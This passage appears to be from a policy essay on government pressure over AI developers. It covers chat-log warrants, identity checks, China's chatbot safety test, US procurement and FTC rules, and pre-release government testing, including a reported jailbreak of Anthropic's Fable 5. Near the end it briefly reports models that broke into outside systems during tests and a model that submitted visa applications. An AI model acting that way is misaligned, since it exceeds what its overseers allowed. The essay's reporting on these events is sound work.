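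In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers the warrant properly limited because the prompts and long answers could match only one person. A warrant for everyone who had searched for a particular street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. She asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protests or abortion. OpenAI's policy requires demands to identify an account unambiguously, which gives it grounds to refuse one that matches thousands of people, but the company can change the policy and a court can overrule it.

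In *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain even a few hours of a phone user's location records from a technology company, so the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The justices left a lower court to decide whether a warrant can justify such a search. The case did not concern chatbots, but a long private conversation with one seems at least as sensitive as a few hours of someone's movements.

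Chat logs can reveal much more than a search history. A search engine might record that someone looked up a drug, while a chat may also record why they take it and whom they are hiding it from. Companies can also store what they infer about a user. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a further risk from AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords, and the user may not know how much it can see.

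Governments can obtain only what a company has kept and can link to a person. Google cut the default period for keeping location histories from 18 months to three and moved the records to users' own phones, which may leave it with nothing to hand over. A chatbot company could delete chats quickly or encrypt them so that its staff can't read them, but it would then struggle to detect a user planning an attack, especially if the signs appear only across many conversations. Canada's demand therefore conflicts with deleting or encrypting chats, the best protection users have from prompt searches.

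### Who may hold an account

From 2007, South Korea tried to end anonymous posting by requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Google disabled uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube in 2009 rather than comply. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It found no clear evidence that the rule had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites and that stored identity data could leak. In 2011, hackers had stolen the details of about 35 million users of two Korean websites.

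Italy was the first Western country to force changes to ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced an order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using ChatGPT. OpenAI geoblocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy information, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and a step in which users gave their age.

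OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so Italy got its concessions without any employees to threaten. This counts against the prediction that states need staff within reach, though EU privacy law allows large fines and other European regulators had started to coordinate their own inquiries. The changes also required little of OpenAI. A child could pass the age check by entering a false date of birth, and the Italian authority later asked for a stronger check.

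OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour. Since August 2026 it has automatically placed anyone it judges to be under 18 in a restricted version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Adults misjudged as minors can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Estimating ages spares most adults from handing over an identity document, but it requires OpenAI to analyse everyone's behaviour. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with a user who is fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening.

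Companies also check users' identities before allowing access to sensitive capabilities. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued document before they can build products on its most advanced models. In 2026 it began giving verified security professionals more freedom to use its models for cybersecurity work. This is sensible because defenders and criminals may make the same request for help finding a software flaw. Anthropic announced that from 8 July it would ask some users for an identity document, a photo or video and a scan of their face, according to ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026). The announcement came three days after the American order that barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, but a new privacy policy usually takes longer than that to prepare.

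Identity checks, whatever their purpose, change what a state can ask for next. Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone in June, but a company that has checked its users' passports could obey a similar order by excluding only the people the order names. That would do much less damage to everyone else, but it would also make such an order easier for a government to issue. In the terms of the decision rule, C falls for the company, and so does the cost to the state of carrying out its threat. Governments have already taken an interest in individual customers. Stratfor's *U.S.: Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to organisations the administration approved.

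AI developers close most accounts under their own policies, without the kind of court order that made X block accounts in Brazil. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of those bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about one in nine. The 11.4 million figure includes accounts that broke Anthropic's rules on which countries it serves, and it doesn't show how many bans any government wanted.

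The United States has also begun to control who may rent the computers developers use to train and run models. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced American chips had been using them remotely in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To tell whether it needs a licence, a foreign data centre operator must know who its customers are and who owns them. Because these operators need American chips, the United States can get them to check their customers even where it can't threaten their staff or close a market to them.

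## Demands about what AI models say

Governments have also tried to influence what models tell people, using licences, contracts, investigations, public embarrassment and blocks. The method partly determines where a developer makes the change, and so whether one country's demand affects answers in others.

### China's entrance exam

China tests a chatbot's answers before releasing the chatbot to the public. Article 17 of its 2023 Interim Measures requires a security assessment for certain generative AI services, and the national cybersecurity standards committee published the criteria in March 2024, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A stricter version of the criteria took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the assessment is part of the filing a developer makes to the regulator before launch.

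The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest range from copyright infringement and defamation to unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Developers write test questions about these risks, draw samples from them and score the model:

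| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank must include questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. A chatbot that avoids politics altogether therefore fails. It has to discuss the approved subjects acceptably.

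The 90% threshold applies to the model's unfiltered output, so a developer can't pass just by adding a strict classifier and has to change the training. The standard also excludes any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Developers also filter with a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly, and suspend users who repeatedly type forbidden things.

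If a model misses any one of these thresholds, its output is "non-compliant". The standard sets no fine for this, but a developer that can't complete the filing can't launch. In the decision rule, p is close to 1 and L is the whole Chinese market, so resistance would make little sense. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard.

It is less clear how strictly officials apply the requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, doubts that they can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. However, the text requires at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, while developers reportedly have to prepare 5,000 to 10,000, so the regulator may demand more than the published text requires.

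Refusals that a developer trains into a model also affect people abroad. *The chat-bot culture wars are here*, Roose's July 2025 article in the *New York Times*, reports that American conservatives were pointing to Chinese chatbots that wouldn't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as an argument for action against political bias in American models.

### The American government as a customer

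President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see that they are there.

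The administration explains its reasons in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It argues that Americans will increasingly learn and get their news through AI, so a hidden agenda in a model could mislead a great many people. As an example, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope when asked for pictures of them. The administration accepts that the government should be reluctant to regulate private models, but holds that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

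This argument is good but incomplete. An agency that uses AI to answer citizens' questions needs correct answers, and any customer may choose its tools. But the order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. Americans disagree about those concepts, so a model that set out both sides could be neutral in the ordinary sense and still include material that the order treats as distortion.

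The budget office turned the order into contract terms that December. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

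An agency that wants more assurance can ask a vendor about its system prompts, content filters and results on bias tests, such as pairs of matching questions about opposing political subjects. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with another government's regulations. For example, if OpenAI restricted a model to satisfy Emirati law and then offered it to an American agency, the agency could ask about the restriction. A home state can use its purchasing to find out what its companies have conceded to host states.

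If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving little attention to existing contracts. The guidance also exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. This exemption could be a large gap, because the contracts that Roose described as the administration's leverage were Defense Department awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each.

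The minimum requirements are mostly for documentation, much of which developers already publish. A developer that does need to change its model's answers could change them for federal agencies alone by giving those agencies their own system prompt. But the order concerns how developers build models, and a company that wants one model for all its customers might train the model on the principles. The American government's terms would then affect the model's answers in every country where the company operates.

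Genevieve Lakier, a University of Chicago law professor who studies jawboning, told Roose that the order "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning". In her view, the government dislikes the output of a company's product and is therefore withholding money the company would otherwise receive. Officials replied that they needed procurement rules to stop developers from biasing their models' output.

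The dispute is over whether the government is choosing a tool for its own use or paying to change what everyone else reads. The budget office's guidance supports the administration's position, because a vendor can comply largely by disclosing its methods. The order singles out one ideology, which supports Lakier's position. She also thought the order might go unchallenged even if it was unconstitutional, and said she was surprised by "how easily these powerful companies have folded".

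### Missouri's letters and the FTC's proposal

Two weeks before that order, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots' rankings of presidents. A non-profit group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last, and one refused to answer. Bailey (2025) objected that Trump had moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states, and had Jewish relatives. He treated the ranking as a factual error, and therefore as a possible breach of Missouri's consumer protection law.

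Bailey asked the companies for "voluntary compliance" with a demand for records, including every document on why a chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably. He did not order a different ranking, but he hinted that the companies might lose the legal immunity that platforms have under federal law. The Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek told Platformer that officials can use such records to shame a company into changing its policies, even if they would lose in court.

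No lawsuit followed, according to *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the American free-speech group FIRE. FIRE has no doubt that the threat put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers, but gives no example of a revised answer. Outsiders would struggle to identify one, because a chatbot's rankings can change between versions for many reasons. Any change made in training would also have affected users outside Missouri.

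A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a similar theory for the whole country. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the reasoning. The FTC argues that AI companies lead customers to expect the most accurate answer the technology allows, so a company deceives them if it secretly trains its model to serve some other purpose, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustices.

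The proposal concerns intentional steering. It excludes hallucinations, the false statements a model produces because of its technical limits, unless the company misleads people about how common they are. A company can avoid liability by telling users clearly what it steers its model toward, though a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough.

Under the FTC's proposal, obeying a US state's law would not be an excuse. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which it thinks could push developers to alter their models' answers for fear of liability for discrimination. The proposal could also affect businesses that adapt someone else's model, even if they have little control over how it works.

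Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC includes public pressure over politically sensitive answers among the motives that might lead a company to steer its model. Read literally, this means a company could be deceiving its customers if it quietly moved Trump up the ranking to satisfy Bailey. The current FTC seems very unlikely to bring that case. Much of the FTC's power under such a policy would come from choosing which cases of steering to pursue.

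Groups that seldom agree opposed the FTC's proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the FTC would be judging viewpoints and inviting jawboning. A Washington Legal Foundation lawyer warned against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026).

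If the FTC adopts the policy, a developer can add a disclosure to the American version of its chatbot, which would not affect users in other countries, or retrain the model, which would probably change its answers everywhere.

### A senator and Google's Gemma

Gemma is a family of small models that Google makes for developers and lets anyone download. On 29 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, complained at a hearing that Gemma had invented a child rape accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. The hearing was about how the previous administration had pressured technology companies into silencing Americans. A Google executive replied that all such models hallucinate and that the company was working hard to reduce the problem.

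Blackburn then learned that Gemma had also made up an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news articles that didn't exist. In a letter dated 30 October, Blackburn (2025) gave Google a week to explain the failure and list its measures for removing the false material. She also asked what the company had done about political bias and told it to shut the model down "until you can control it".

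The next day, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google explained that non-developers had been using the model to ask factual questions, a use Google had never intended. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that Google did not attribute the withdrawal to Blackburn but acted within hours of her publishing the letter. Whitwam also notes that Google was fighting several antitrust lawsuits and had reason to avoid giving politicians more grounds to attack it.

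The withdrawal restricted access to Gemma but did not change the model. Google announced no limit by country, so users abroad also lost access through AI Studio. Developers everywhere could still use Gemma through Google's API or download it. Blackburn wrote again three weeks later to complain that copies were still running in hundreds of other products (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025)). She was right, because a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them.

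She also argued that Google could have prevented the accusation in Gemma, since its flagship model, Gemini, did not repeat it. That doesn't follow, because Gemini is much larger, and a small model can store far fewer facts about individual politicians.

### Blocking Grok

In July 2025 a court in Ankara, Turkey, blocked some content from xAI's chatbot, Grok, after prosecutors objected to replies that insulted President Erdoğan. This was an early case of a court acting against a chatbot's answers. Because Grok often answers people in public posts on X, the court could treat its answers like anyone else's posts. Such an order hides the posts in one country without altering the model.

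In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia's regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January (Newswav, *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, 2026). On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, the first country to do so (Reuters, *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images*, 2026). Malaysia followed on 11 January, citing images of women and minors.

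The paywall understandably didn't satisfy them. It reduced the number of people who could make such images and made those people easier to trace, but subscribers could still make them.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had added safeguards. The Daily Tribune (2026) reported that the regulator did not say what they were. Indonesia followed on about 1 February in return for a written commitment with concrete steps, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The ministry said it would keep checking X's measures and might suspend Grok again. The threat of another suspension gives Indonesia continuing leverage over X, much as having a local representative in the country does.

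The changes affected users in other countries to different degrees. Reuters describes the paywall, a change to accounts, without any limit by country. But xAI also told the Philippines that it would exclude all pornography from Grok in the local market, according to The News International's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. That promise goes further than stopping sexual images of people who haven't consented, and a national version lets xAI make it without applying the same rule to adults elsewhere.

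### Why answers are harder to police than posts

An official can check within a minute whether a platform has removed a post. A rule about a model's answers is harder to write than a removal order because it has to describe future text in terms developers can use to train the model.

AI developers get little guidance from words like "truthful" and "neutral". Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the FTC hasn't defined accuracy, objectivity or ideological objectives. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Roose that the federal purchasing standard was too vague for any vendor to meet. Even a clear rule might not work as planned. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called controlling a model's many subtle answers a "leading-edge technical problem".

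Checking is also hard because a chatbot's answers vary with the user's earlier chats and the version of the model. The Missouri Attorney General's Office gave conflicting accounts of its main example. Bailey's letter to Microsoft listed Copilot among the three chatbots that ranked Trump last. The office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini instead, so if only three did, at least one of the documents is wrong.

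If a model gives a forbidden answer 1% of the time, an inspector who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A critic who asks 300 times has a 95% chance of getting it at least once, and needs only one screenshot. Whitwam suspects that something like this happened with Gemma, since few people would look up a senator's past in a developer's tool. Vague demands are therefore more powerful than they look, because a company can almost never prove that it has complied, while an official who wants an example of failure can usually find one.

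China deals with this by letting a model pass even if it gives 100 bad answers in 1,000. But developers can train models for the test. The standard itself suggests training a model on questions that provoke risky answers and then testing it again. If the training questions resemble the test questions, a high score is weak evidence of how the model handles other questions.

The American measures depend on the developer's intentions. The purchasing order forbids judgements that developers encode on purpose, and the FTC's proposal distinguishes deliberate steering from error. This is fairer to companies, which can't prevent every mistake. But evidence of intent is in training instructions, internal messages and test results, so enforcing such a rule means demanding those records. A government doesn't need such records to order a takedown, because the post itself is the evidence.

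### Images, accusations and opinions

The Grok blocks concerned material that governments with very different politics condemned. Regulators can define nonconsensual sexual images of real people without taking a political side, and the images harm the people in them whatever country the user is in. A worldwide ban on making such images takes away little that users have any right to. This case for a worldwide ban doesn't extend to pornography made by and for consenting adults, because countries disagree about it.

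People can also check whether an accusation of a crime is false. Blackburn could show that the accuser and the news report didn't exist, and that Gemma had given the wrong year for her campaign. That complaint was fair. But she also made the much broader claim that Google's models were biased against conservatives, and one invented story can't establish that, since the same models invent stories about all sorts of people.

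Deciding which president was best on antisemitism requires judgement about how much to weigh relevant evidence, such as moving an embassy, against everything else a president said and did. By calling the answer inaccurate, Bailey turned a political disagreement into a consumer complaint. The "woke AI" order also mixes factual errors with political disagreements. Pictures of racially diverse Founding Fathers are wrong if the user asked for a historical scene, but the place of systemic racism in American life is a political question.

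China's standard counts incitement to subvert the state, defamation and obscenity towards the same 90% pass mark, so a developer's pass rate doesn't show whether it worked harder to protect individuals or the Communist Party.

In *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*, Mchangama argues that officials in many countries now go well beyond clearly illegal content and try to influence the ideas people can reach through AI. He cites the Dutch data protection authority, which warned in October 2025 that several chatbots gave voting advice biased towards parties of the far left and far right. This example is weaker than his others, because a public warning cautions voters without interfering with the chatbots' answers.

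## Government access before release and control over release

Google couldn't recall Gemma once people had downloaded it, even though Senator Blackburn wanted it gone. That is one reason governments want to examine a model before its release, especially if it might help someone attack a bank or a power grid. For several years they asked developers for access and usually got it. In June 2026 the US government went further and, for a few weeks, had a say in who could use the best models of two American companies.

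### What testers do

Government testers usually work on a nearly finished model in the weeks before launch. They measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards stop people from using those abilities to cause harm. To measure abilities, they need a version that seldom refuses requests, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. To measure the safeguards, they take the version the public will get and look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past the safeguards.

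Anthropic's June models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

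Testers can't stop a launch themselves, but they can report a bad result to the developer, which is often enough. In 2025, American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. If the developer disagrees, the testers can take their findings to an agency with legal powers. The main American testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do its share of President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

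### From agreements to an executive order

In October 2023 President Biden used a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results. Republicans and much of the industry thought this went too far. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government test their major new models before release, though no law required it. Trump cancelled Biden's requirement on his first day back in office, but the testing continued. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

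By then an earlier Mythos model had alarmed Washington. Anthropic had shared it with only a limited group in April, warning that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for wider release. The White House drafted an order on testing and invited AI executives to the signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Officials disagreed about how strict the testing programme should be and how far it should be mandatory. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a 30-day version on 2 June.

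The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out the process:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
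3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer allowed the full 30 days and then gave only its partners access for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days.

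Section 3(c) disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, so it doesn't affect the government's powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to restrict exports of sensitive technology.

The law firm Ropes & Gray saw other ways the programme could become less voluntary. The threshold is classified, so developers may not know beforehand whether a model crosses it, and the public cannot comment on it. When most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, it tends to become the expected standard, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Foreign developers' own governments may also object to their handing an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

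### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Officials had made clear to the company that this launch would be the order's first test case, according to sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells Anthropic's models, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

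On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

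The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and told Fox Business that it hadn't taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough. The official also said that Anthropic had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. By this account, the government gave no details in its first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Nearly everyone involved spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't settle who was at fault.

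The disagreement about the jailbreak is easier to assess. Administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. It also reported that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The government has published no evidence for its view. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that imposed the ban, considered both its old and new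 safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government had reason to act quickly. Without its safeguards, the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Officials who feared a serious jailbreak might reasonably have preferred a mistaken ban, which they could lift, to a weekend of attacks. But export controls were a poor tool because they apply to foreigners, and an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed online for Americans and still had the same weakness.

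### How Anthropic got its models back

Tom Brown, an Anthropic founder, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei kept his distance from the talks to reduce friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials cared most about who used a model, because they could approve a short list of American organisations but not the general public. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

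In return, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, which stops the reported jailbreak but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The company published no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the benefit. When a request is blocked, users get a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they lose some quality but not the whole service.

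Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers get the model and its safeguards before broad release, and Anthropic's technical staff work alongside them.
- **Information.** Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test its fixes, and show them its reports on threats before publication.
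- **Resources.** It will set up teams for shared research priorities and give the government a "significant" amount of computing power for testing and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and its competitors on voluntary security and evaluation standards for the industry.

The classifier dealt with the government's complaint, but the commitments go well beyond it, since fixing one jailbreak doesn't require a share of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic stood to lose more than sales, however, because weeks earlier it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation above $900 billion. It was also already fighting the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. The commitments were a small burden by comparison, and some of them extended work Anthropic was already doing.

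One source told Axios that the government might not have imposed the controls if there had been an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on what it adds to attackers' abilities. A scale would not have prevented a dispute over that score, but both sides would have been judging the method by the same criteria.

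### GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI before launch to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners with government approval. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had made such a request before a release. A source said that the model had abilities like those of Mythos, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved it.

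OpenAI agreed to stagger the release. On 26 June it began a preview for a few trusted partners, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of customers and received feedback on them. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service.

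Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI had made this clear to the government. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders against cyberattacks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not list them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The White House said that week that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Each description suits the side that gave it, because a green light reassures OpenAI's customers, while an administration that has disclaimed any licensing power can't easily admit to granting a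 licence.

Governments should find requests before launch more productive than bans, because developers can accept them more easily. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview, and Fable 5 was offline for 19. If a day of lost sales cost the same in both cases, OpenAI should have complied only if it put the chance of a similar ban above about 68%. But withdrawing a model that customers have built into their products does more damage than delaying one they have never used, and OpenAI could go on selling GPT-5.5 during the preview. Fable 5 was also still offline on 26 June, and nobody knew how long that would last.

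Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained of an informal licensing system without consistent rules or transparency. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and the other company could do little about it.

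### A framework nobody can read

The government finished the framework for voluntary testing by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later, officials went through it with leading AI companies at the White House. The officials had no plans to publish it, and only companies that might take part would know the details, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

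*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. They have some reason to be, since three of their largest competitors helped shape rules that the smaller companies might not be able to read.

Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, obtained 132 pages of records about it through a records request and a lawsuit, and shared them with Marcus, an AI researcher and critic. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

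Altman had predicted that OpenAI's next release would go much more smoothly. But the government has not published which models it tested under the framework, how long testers had them, or what developers changed as a result, so outsiders can say very little about how it handled later models.

There is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them which abilities worry the NSA most. These risks don't justify hiding the deadlines, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, or any procedure for contesting a decision.

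### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The accord followed several incidents in which models broke into outside computer systems during tests.

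*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that sets out four layers of control for frontier models. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including whether the models access systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

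Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws or regulations may follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire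 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
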